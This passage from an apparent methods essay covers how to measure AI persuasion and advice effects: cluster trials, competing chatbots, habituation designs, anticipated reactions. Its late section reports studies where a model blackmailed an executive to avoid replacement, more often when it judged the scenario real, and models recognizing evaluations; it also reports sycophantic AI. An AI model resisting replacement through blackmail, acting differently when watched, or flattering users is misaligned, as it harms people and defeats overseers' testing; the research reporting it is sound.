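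Researchers can measure such effects by randomizing whole groups, such as towns. In the earlier petition example, a chatbot raised the share of people who signed from 30% to 40%. Suppose researchers choose ten of twenty towns at random and give the chatbot to half the residents of each chosen town. In those towns, 40% of the people with the chatbot sign, as do 35% of their neighbors, who have heard its arguments secondhand. In the other ten towns, 30% sign.

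Comparing people with their neighbors gives an effect of 5 percentage points. Comparing towns gives 37.5% − 30%, or 7.5 points per resident. Since half the residents had a conversation, each conversation produced an average of 0.15 signatures, three times the estimate from comparing neighbors. Researchers could also vary the share of residents who get the chatbot from town to town, which would show whether its influence spreads faster as more people use it.

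Interference can also make an individual trial overstate an effect. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of a medical algorithm that encourages physicians to transfer patients to intensive care, where beds are limited. If a patient whose physician uses the algorithm gets the last bed, a patient in the control group may not get one. The difference between them appears in the trial as an effect of the algorithm, but the number of people in intensive care hasn't changed. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing groups that are unlikely to affect one another, such as hospitals. Only 11 of the 274 trials they reviewed randomized groups of decision-makers.

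An experiment that randomizes whole towns needs many more people than one that randomizes individuals. Residents of a town resemble one another, so questioning 200 of them provides less information than questioning 200 people from all over the country. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people per group and r is the correlation between members of the same group. With 100 towns, 200 people in each and a correlation of only 0.02, a sample of 20,000 provides about as much information as 4,000 people sampled independently.

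### When rivals use AI too

Most trials expose people to one persuader, but campaigns usually compete for the same voters. Druckman's framework for persuasion research lists competition as one feature of a setting. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026) tested short videos about a proposed security law in China. Videos that supported the law made people 4.8 percentage points less willing to give the government critical feedback, while videos that criticized it made them 6.6 points more willing. If a person saw both kinds and the effects added, they would mostly cancel, leaving a rise of 1.8 points.

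The effects of opposing chatbots could also cancel out. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot in Lin and colleagues' experiment moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. If an equally effective pro-Trump chatbot then talked to the same voters, they might end up about where they started.

Each campaign can still have power when their effects cancel out. Suppose half the voters support a ballot measure, the yes campaign's chatbot raises support by 10 percentage points, and the no campaign's lowers it by 10. With both in use, support stays at 50%. If the yes campaign withdrew its chatbot, support would fall to 40%, so its M is still 0.10. The chatbots have no combined effect on the vote, but each campaign now needs one to avoid losing votes.

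The effects of opposing campaigns cancel only if both sides can reach the same people with similar systems. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that access to AI could strengthen the wealthy organizations that already spend the most on persuasion, but that cheap, widely available AI could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with them.

AI may also replace persuasion that would have happened anyway, in which case a campaign gains only the difference between the AI's effect and that of the people it replaces. Estimating the total effect on a population therefore requires knowing how often AI adds a conversation and how often it replaces one. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

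### When everyone gets the system

A small trial leaves most of the world as it was. Suppose 1,000 readers of a local newspaper start getting their news from a chatbot that summarizes its articles. This barely affects the newspaper, and the trial measures how summaries affect what people believe. If all its readers switch, the newspaper may lose its income and publish less, and the chatbot will have less to summarize. The effect on people's beliefs could then be quite different from the one the trial measured.

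Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on their first set of Meta advertisements, but they note that advertising costs tend to rise before a major election because campaigns compete for the same space. If every campaign advertised a chatbot, each conversation would probably cost more than $3.68. Uptake might also fall as invitations to debate an AI became less novel.

People could also learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as coming from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak so far, because labeling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. But these are early results, since such messages are still fairly new.

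Randomizing towns or regions would reveal some of these changes, such as the loss of a local newspaper. It would miss changes that affect the whole country at once, because they would affect the control regions too. To estimate those, researchers have to combine a trial with a model of how publishers, advertisers and users would respond, and the estimate will depend partly on that model.

### Many advisers or one

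People have long taken advice from friends, newspapers and professionals, and each may sway them a little. AI differs if one system advises very many people and sways them all in the same direction.

Suppose 1,000,000 people are about to vote and each consults an adviser who makes them two percentage points more likely to vote one way. In one country there are 1,000 advisers with 1,000 clients each, and each adviser independently favors yes or no with equal probability. An adviser who favors yes adds about 20 yes votes, and one who favors no removes about 20. With so many advisers, most of this cancels. The total typically moves by about

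20 × √1,000 ≈ 630 votes

or 0.06 percentage points, and it's equally likely to move in either direction. In another country, everyone consults the same AI model, which favors yes. It adds 20,000 yes votes, a shift of two full percentage points.

Each voter is swayed equally strongly in both countries, and a trial of any single adviser would find the same two-point effect. The totals differ only because the influences point the same way in one country and not in the other. If 75% of the 1,000 advisers favored yes, the total would move by (0.75 − 0.25) × 2, or one percentage point. So having many AI companies prevents a large shift only if their models lean in different directions. Models trained on similar data by similar methods might all lean the same way, in which case ten of them would have much the same effect as a single model used by everyone.

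Human advisers aren't independent either. Local newspapers may belong to the same owner, and friends often share political views. A fair comparison would measure how far advisers of each kind lean in the same direction. Researchers could ask many models the same questions and estimate how far each model's answers move people. They would need to keep the sign of each effect when adding them up, because averaging only the sizes would make the two countries look identical.

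### Close votes and lopsided ones

Whether a two-point shift changes the result depends on how close the vote is. Suppose an AI raises support for a measure by two points, or 20,000 votes out of 1,000,000. If support would have been 49% without the AI, the measure passes with 51%. If it would have been 40%, the measure still fails with 42%.

Dahl's measure applies to the outcome of a vote as well as to the individual votes. In his example about Lyndon Johnson, the response was a collective one, that at least two-thirds of the Democratic senators would back a proposal. If x is "the measure passes", the AI's M is 1 in the close vote and 0 in the lopsided one, although its average M over individual votes is 0.02 in both.

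Nobody knows the result of a vote in advance, so M for the outcome usually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecast puts support for a ballot measure at 49%, with a normally distributed error (standard deviation two points), and the AI adds two points of support. The ballot measure then has about a 31% chance of passing without the AI and a 69% chance with it, so M is about 0.38. If the forecast were 40%, the AI would make almost no difference to the chance of passing.

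Even 300 changed votes can decide a presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 300 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, the margin would have moved by 600 votes and Gore would have won the state. Persuading 300 nonvoters to vote for Gore would have moved the margin by only 300, which was not enough to change the result.

Almost any influence, including bad weather, would have been decisive in Florida that year, so the ability to shift 300 votes is not a large amount of power in general. But a campaign that can predict which elections will be close can concentrate the same chatbot there and change more outcomes than it would by using it everywhere.

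### When people use the system again and again

The population estimate above treats each person as having one conversation whose effect then fades, but many people use AI every day, which may renew the effect. Suppose a monthly conversation raises support by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. If the effects simply add, the total immediately after each conversation approaches 10 / (1 − 0.40), or about 17 points. If people get bored or start to resist, the total will be lower. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound persuasion.

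Repeated use can also change how people respond to advice. A physician may learn when to trust a diagnostic tool, start accepting everything it recommends, or become annoyed and ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that distinguish these changes. Each compares the results of a particular decision, say a physician's 20th patient, under two different histories:

| Effect | Average result with this history | Minus average result with this history |
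|---|---|---|
| Global | AI for every patient so far | No AI at any point |
| Immediate | AI for the first time with this patient | No AI at any point |
| Habituation | AI for every patient so far | AI for the first time with this patient |
| Skilling | AI for every earlier patient, but not this one | No AI at any point |

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because "AI for the first time" is added once and subtracted once.

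Suppose researchers record whether physicians diagnose their 20th patient correctly and whether the diagnosis matches the AI's, which the researchers also generate, but hide, when a physician has no access to it. The figures are invented:

| History | Correct | Matches the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 70% | 60% |
| AI for the first time | 78% | 70% |
| AI for every patient so far | 74% | 85% |
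| AI for every earlier patient, but not this one | 66% | 60% |

The immediate effect on accuracy is +8 percentage points and the habituation effect is −4, so the global effect is +4. The corresponding effects on agreement with the AI are +10, +15 and +25. With use, the AI's influence over diagnoses has grown while its benefit to accuracy has shrunk. The skilling effect on accuracy is −4 points, so physicians who lose the tool diagnose less accurately than those who never had it.

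Wang and Baiocchi point out that a positive immediate effect followed by negative habituation can mean either that people have come to rely on the tool too much or that they have begun to ignore it. They suggest interviews to find out which, and rates of agreement would also help. In this example agreement rises from 70% to 85%, which suggests overreliance. If it had fallen, the physicians would probably have been ignoring the tool. When the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people may need practice before they use the tool on real cases.

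### Staggering who gets the AI and when

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers randomly assign some decision-makers to have the AI throughout the trial and others never to have it. A third group starts without the AI and gains access at randomly assigned times, while a fourth starts with it and loses access at randomly assigned times.

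Researchers can measure three effects by comparing groups at the 20th decision. The immediate effect is the difference between people who have just gained access and people who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had access all along and people who have just gained it. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost access and people who have never had it.

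Many trials instead randomize each decision separately. The Wisconsin bail trial came close to this by showing the judge the risk assessment's printout in every other case. By the 20th case the judge had seen about ten printouts, so even the cases without one don't show how a judge who had never used the assessment would decide. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that earlier printouts affected later decisions, but Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai's team acknowledged the test might have been too weak to detect an effect. A staggered design would have required more judges.

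Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the resulting error could be under a simple model of growing reliance. Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time, and long exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. In decisions between two options, this raises accuracy by 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 points. In a long trial that provides the tool for a random half of decisions, people build up only half of this reliance, so the trial underestimates the tool's global effect on accuracy by 5 points. It would also underestimate how much the tool influences what people decide.

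The staggered design is less precise because each comparison uses only some of the participants. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision when past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered little. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. Researchers with a small sample who care only about the global effect would do better to give some people the AI for every decision and others no AI at all, though this design can't show whether the effect comes from the advice itself or from growing used to it.

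The review covered 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. It included only trials with repeated decisions, so everyone who had the algorithm could have changed how they used it. Yet only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lasted after the algorithm was removed. This count is approximate because an AI tool did the initial screening and data extraction, and one of the researchers then had to correct whether 36 of the trials had examined this.

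These methods also assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, but a chatbot that remembers its users may adapt to them. If people follow its advice more often after six months, they may have become more trusting, or the chatbot may have learned which advice they will accept. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving some long-term users a version with its memory erased.

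## Detecting anticipated reactions

People often change their behavior because they expect someone to act. A legislature may drop a bill because it expects a veto, so the president gets his way without vetoing anything. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Similarly, job applicants may rewrite their applications because they expect software to read them, even if a person reads them in the end.

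Anticipated reactions are hard to fit into Dahl's definition of power, which requires A's act to come before the response. One solution is to count an announcement as the act. An employer announces AI screening, and applicants then rewrite their applications. But applicants may also expect AI screening because of something they read in the news, and then it is less clear whose power their rewriting reflects.

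### What a trial of the action misses

Suppose an employer lets people revise their applications until a deadline. AI software screens each application when it arrives and warns applicants with low scores. The response, x, is rewriting the application to suit the software at any time before the deadline.

If nobody used or expected AI screening, 30% of applicants would rewrite their applications. If applicants expected screening but the employer never used it, 85% would. If they expected it and the employer used it, 90% would, because its warnings would prompt a few more people to rewrite.

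Now suppose the employer tells everyone about the software and researchers randomly choose whose applications it screens. They find that 90% of the screened group and 85% of the control group rewrite. The software has tripled the rate of rewriting, but the employer might conclude from the difference of 5 percentage points that it hardly affects applicants.

Write P(1, 0) for the share who rewrite when they expect screening (the first number) but it doesn't run (the second), and so on. Then

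P(1, 1) − P(0, 0) = [P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)] + [P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)]

or 60 = 5 + 55 in percentage points. The trial measured only the 5 points that come from running the software. The other 55 come from expecting it.

The trial's control group is contaminated because it already lives with the AI whose effect researchers want to measure. Random assignment doesn't help, since both groups expect the screening equally, and subtracting one group's results from the other's removes any effect they share. This can happen even if nobody in the control group has met anyone in the treatment group.

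Past exposure can also contaminate a control group, as when the Wisconsin judge decided cases without the risk assessment after seeing it in many others. The staggered design that Wang and Baiocchi propose deals with past exposure but assumes that people don't react to future access. A physician who knows a diagnostic tool will arrive next month might put off learning to read a difficult kind of scan, and the design would count her as unaffected.

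### Randomizing the expectation

To measure both parts, researchers have to randomize what people expect separately from what the AI does. This produces four groups, including one that the software screens without their expecting it. Suppose half of that group would rewrite:

| | Screening doesn't run | Screening runs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants don't expect it | 30% | 50% |
| Applicants expect it | 85% | 90% |

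The fourth group shows that the 60-point total can be divided into 20 and 40 as well as 5 and 55. Running the software adds 5 points when applicants expect it but 20 when they don't, because more people are left for the warnings to prompt. Expectation adds 55 points if the software is off and 40 if it is on, so researchers should report all four rates instead of a single "effect of expectation".

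Filling these groups may require deceiving people, and laws increasingly require organizations to disclose AI assessment. Researchers could avoid the deception by telling half the applicants that they have a 90% chance of AI screening and the other half that they have a 10% chance, then assigning screening by lottery at those rates. Each half would include some people who get screening and some who don't. The stated chances differ by 80 percentage points instead of 100, so if rewriting increases linearly with the stated chance, the 55-point effect would appear as 44 points.

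Telling the control group nothing about who or what will assess them is not enough, because people form expectations anyway. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company hadn't mentioned who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69. Those who more strongly suspected an algorithm tended to report adjusting their behavior more, although the correlation was only 0.12.

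### Applicants who expect an AI to judge them

Goergen and colleagues tested whether people present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. Their 12 studies had 13,342 participants. In most of them, the researchers randomly assigned people to be told that either an AI or a human would assess them, then asked them to describe themselves. No AI had assessed anyone when they answered, so the difference between the groups measures only the effect of what they expected.

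In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor said they would approach a task more analytically (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitively (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed more strongly that their assessor valued analytical traits.

Another experiment included a group who described themselves without any mention of assessment. Among the 1,138 people who completed both stages, analytical ratings in the first stage averaged 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised the rating by 0.43 points compared with no assessment, but 0.18 of that would have occurred with a human assessor too. An employer that replaces human assessors with AI can expect a shift of about 0.25 points. On a scale from 1 to 7, M therefore averages 0.25 / 6 ≈ 0.04 over the possible thresholds.

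Even a small shift could change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who rated themselves above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them would have crossed the threshold by chance, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. The net change in how many people qualify is that 27% minus the share who qualified only under human assessment.

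Four later experiments gave participants a reason to care about the result. They ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and the researchers told them truthfully that their performance would determine entry to a paid research pool. Adding up the ranks of the four analytical traits gives a score from 10 (all four ranked first) to 26 (all four ranked last):

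| Median score in each experiment | AI | Human | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 16 | 18 | None |
| AI, after considering how their beliefs about it could be wrong | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| AI, after writing why it might focus on emotion and intuition | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| AI first, with a human making the final decision | 18 | 20 | 19 |

People consistently presented themselves as more analytical to an AI. The effect disappeared when they questioned their beliefs about the AI, and slightly reversed when they wrote down why the AI might focus on emotion and intuition. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about what AI values caused the effect. Leaving the final decision to a human reduced the effect but did not remove it.

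That belief may be false. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a "rule of misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly does what they think another person wants, then discovers they misread that person. Applicants make this mistake when they hide their intuition from software that would have rewarded it. M still counts their response, so an employer can have a high M for making applicants sound analytical even if it doesn't want them to and may hire worse people as a result.

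The evidence from real hiring is weaker than the experimental evidence. Goergen and colleagues posted two identical freelance jobs, one with AI assessment and one with human assessment, and analyzed 278 applications. Applicants to the AI-assessed job rated themselves as more analytical (4.41 versus 4.02). However, the researchers alternated batches of invitations and could not guarantee random assignment. People also chose whether to apply, so the mention of AI may have attracted more analytical applicants rather than changing how applicants described themselves.

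Most of the other participants came from Prolific, and the studies measured how people describe themselves rather than how they would work. The announcements were also hard to miss, whereas a line about AI in a long privacy notice might change very little. Because the effect depends on a popular belief about AI, it could shrink or reverse as people get used to systems that discuss feelings fluently.

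### People who think they are training an AI

People may also change what they do because an AI will learn from it. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments by the university's Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, published in 2024. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a small sum, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

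Those participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained the AI. Kool suggests they may have formed a habit.

The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, so it isn't clear that they wanted to make the AI fairer. Kool notes that they may just have followed their natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair. Whatever their motives, their behavior persisted after the training, so an experiment that had each person play first as a trainer and then as an ordinary player would understate the effect. Suppose people reject 40% of unfair offers if they have never heard of the training, 60% while they train the AI and 55% afterward. Comparing the last two figures gives an effect of 5 percentage points, when the effect of being told about the training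 is 20.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Officials may follow an AI's recommendation because they expect others to blame them if they depart from it and something goes wrong. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can share the blame with the tool's designers if the tool recommended release, but she has no excuse if it advised against it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for anticipated reactions in Kentucky bail decisions between 2011 and 2013. Judges there already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail when that risk was low or moderate. The state still calculated risk the same way, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

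Albright compared how decisions changed after June 2011 in low- and moderate-risk cases with how they changed in high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation. Subtracting the change in the high-risk cases removes the effect of anything that influenced all cases equally, such as a general move toward leniency. Because this was not a randomized trial, the estimate would still include the effect of any other change in June 2011 that affected only the low- and moderate-risk cases.

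Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. But the policy also required judges to consider the risk prediction, which some had apparently ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used the prediction in about 80% of cases, and adjusted the estimate to account for the rest. For defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in relative terms. For people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would have seen as low risk, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

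Albright argues that the results fit a theory in which recommendations make mistakes less damaging to judges. The results do count against the idea that judges only learned about risk from the recommendations. But judges may also have read a recommendation as an instruction from the state, or as a sign of how much risk their colleagues thought acceptable. A judge with a few minutes per case might follow it to save effort.

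Evidence from elections makes the concern about blame more plausible. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. The tool's advice probably didn't become more informative for just the few weeks before an election.

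However, fear of blame doesn't make judges follow every recommendation. Dyevre cites several studies in which judges frequently overrode the advice, as the Utah judges did when advised to release people without cash bail. A recommendation to release gives judges some protection from blame, but they get little public blame for detaining people anyway, because nobody sees what the detained people would have done if released.

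Randomizing whether a judge sees a recommendation measures the combined effect of the advice and the fear of blame. To separate them, researchers could also randomize whether the recommendation goes into the public case file, and tell the judge whether it will. Suppose judges make the recommended decision in 45% of cases without a recommendation, 50% when only they can see it and 60% when the public can see it too. The private advice accounts for 5 percentage points and the expectation of public scrutiny for another 10. Most of the software's power over the decision would then depend on the voters and journalists who might read the file.

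### Creators who adapt before a ranking changes

People who make videos or run websites have a strong reason to anticipate a ranking system, because their income can depend on it. Hardt and colleagues note that video creators might adjust the length, type or description of their videos to improve their predicted ranking. They model this as strategic classification, in which people know the rule used to classify them and change whatever it measures if they would gain more than they lose by doing so.

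Suppose a video site announces that it will promote videos of at least ten minutes. Promotion is worth $50 to a creator, and each extra minute costs $20 to make. A creator with an eight-minute video will spend $40 to lengthen it, but one with a seven-minute video won't spend $60. Every creator whose video is too short by two and a half minutes or less will lengthen it, and they can all do so before the site promotes any videos.

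In the model, the site's power depends on how much creators will spend to meet its rule. A monopoly can get them to spend up to the full value of using its service, but competition and other options reduce the site's power. If a rival site would pay $30 for the same video without the extra minutes, meeting the rule is worth only $20 more than ignoring it, and only creators within one minute of the threshold lengthen their videos.

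An experiment on a small share of viewers can measure how they respond to a ranking, but it would miss how creators respond to the prospect of it. If the site tested the rule on 1% of its audience, promotion would be worth about 50 cents to each creator, and nobody would lengthen a video. The browser-extension experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues has the same limitation, since no website owner had reason to redesign a site for 85 people's search results.

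An experiment that comes too late can understate a firm's power. Performative power is measured relative to current behavior, so if creators have already lengthened their videos because they expect the new rule, the firm will appear to have hardly any power over video length.

Researchers could instead randomize what creators expect, by announcing the rule to some of them and applying it to their videos for every viewer. But creators compete for the same audience, so promoting some of them takes viewers from the others. Randomizing separate markets, such as different languages, would be better if the platform has enough of them. The model shows only what creators would do if they knew the rule and calculated correctly. Real creators often have to guess the rule, and may adapt to a rule that doesn't exist.

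### Advice that agrees with the user

The party that appears powerful can also be the one that adjusts to the reactions it expects from the other. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, but this doesn't show that he has power over Congress. If anything, Congress has power over him, because he decides what to propose based on how he expects it to vote.

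An AI that recommends whatever its user already favors resembles this president and Dahl's chameleon senator. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to leave their jobs. A chatbot infers each person's preference from their messages and recommends it, and 90 follow the advice. If a coin flip decides the recommendation instead, perhaps only 52% follow it. The recommendation's influence, by the formula for randomized content, is then 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04, so the 90% rate came almost entirely from the chatbot agreeing with what people already preferred.

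Randomized content shows how far the chatbot could steer people toward an option of its choosing, but it doesn't rule out an effect from agreeing with them. Many people lean toward something without doing it, and encouragement may be enough to make them act. Suppose 60% of people who lean toward leaving would leave without advice, and 85% would leave after the chatbot encourages them. Its M for leaving is then 0.25 among these people, even though it never tried to change anyone's preference. The chameleon had no such effect, because his vote didn't make other senators more committed to their own votes.

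*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments on flattering advice with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either readily took their side or didn't. People who received the flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as higher in quality and trusted the AI more.

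So agreement can influence people. But the experiments compared flattering AI with less flattering AI, and the less flattering responses may have caused part of the difference by making people more conciliatory. The experiments also measured what people were willing to do, and someone who leaves a conversation feeling vindicated may still apologize the next day. To estimate M for apologizing, researchers would need a group who thought about the conflict without AI, and would need to find out later who apologized.

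Users' preference for flattering answers gives companies a reason to supply them. If companies do so, users are influencing the AI. Researchers can measure this influence too, for example by giving a model the same account of a job many times and randomly adding that the user wants to leave or wants to stay. If the model recommends leaving 80% of the time when the user wants to leave and 20% when the user wants to stay, the user's M over the recommendation is 0.60.

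### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from evaluations or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well score higher.

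Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. The researchers did not randomize what the model concluded, so something else about those runs might explain part of the gap. A model about to blackmail someone might also be less likely to call the situation a test.

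A trial can mismeasure an AI's power if the AI uses different means of influence in the trial than in ordinary use. If a chatbot pressures users less when a conversation looks like an experiment, the trial will correctly estimate the effect of the restrained behavior but underestimate the chatbot's effect in ordinary use. A trial could also overestimate the effect if a model treats a researcher's instruction to persuade as an exercise and argues harder than it would for a real campaign.

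The remedy is similar to the one for applicants. Researchers can randomly add or remove signs of a test, such as a tidy invented scenario or a mention of a study, and see whether the model's messages change. They can also run the trial inside a product that people already use, with the users' consent, so that the model receives its usual kind of input. Finding no difference would be evidence that the model doesn't respond to the signs they varied, though it might respond to others nobody thought of.

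### Comparing places with and without the system

When expectations spread through the news and conversation, randomizing what individuals are told may not leave a control group that expects no AI. Researchers can instead randomize whole towns, as in the petition example. Employers in some towns would announce and use AI screening, while employers in the others would promise to use only human readers. The difference between the two groups of towns would include the effect of applicants rewriting their materials in anticipation of AI screening, which a trial within one town would not capture.

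Towns also differ in size and in the kinds of jobs they offer, so researchers usually compare how much each set of towns changes, as Albright did with bail cases. Suppose the share of applicants who rewrite rises from 30% to 90% in the towns with screening and from 30% to 40% in the others. The usual estimate of screening's effect is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. Subtracting the 10 points is right if applicants everywhere had started to rewrite more for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of jobs. But if people in the comparison towns rewrote because they expected screening to reach them next, AI screening caused those 10 points too, and its full effect is 60 points.

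Timing can help distinguish these explanations. If rewriting in the comparison towns was steady for years and jumped in the week of the announcement, anticipation is the more likely cause. Researchers could also ask applicants there whether they expect an AI to read their applications. They would do better to start measuring before anyone hears of the plan, and to choose towns far apart, because many people apply for jobs in other towns.

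These designs need places without the system, and for some kinds of AI there may soon be none. If every large employer screens applications with AI, researchers can still measure what happens when one switches models or changes its rules, but they can no longer observe the 30% who would rewrite if there were no AI screening. Earlier records give some idea of that figure, but the labor market and the applicants will have changed since.

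Employers could also withdraw the system from randomly chosen towns. That would measure the effect of removing it, which may be much smaller than the effect of introducing it. If rewriting fell only from 90% to 80%, the reason might be that 80% of today's applicants would have rewritten anyway, or that they had learned to write that way over years of screening.
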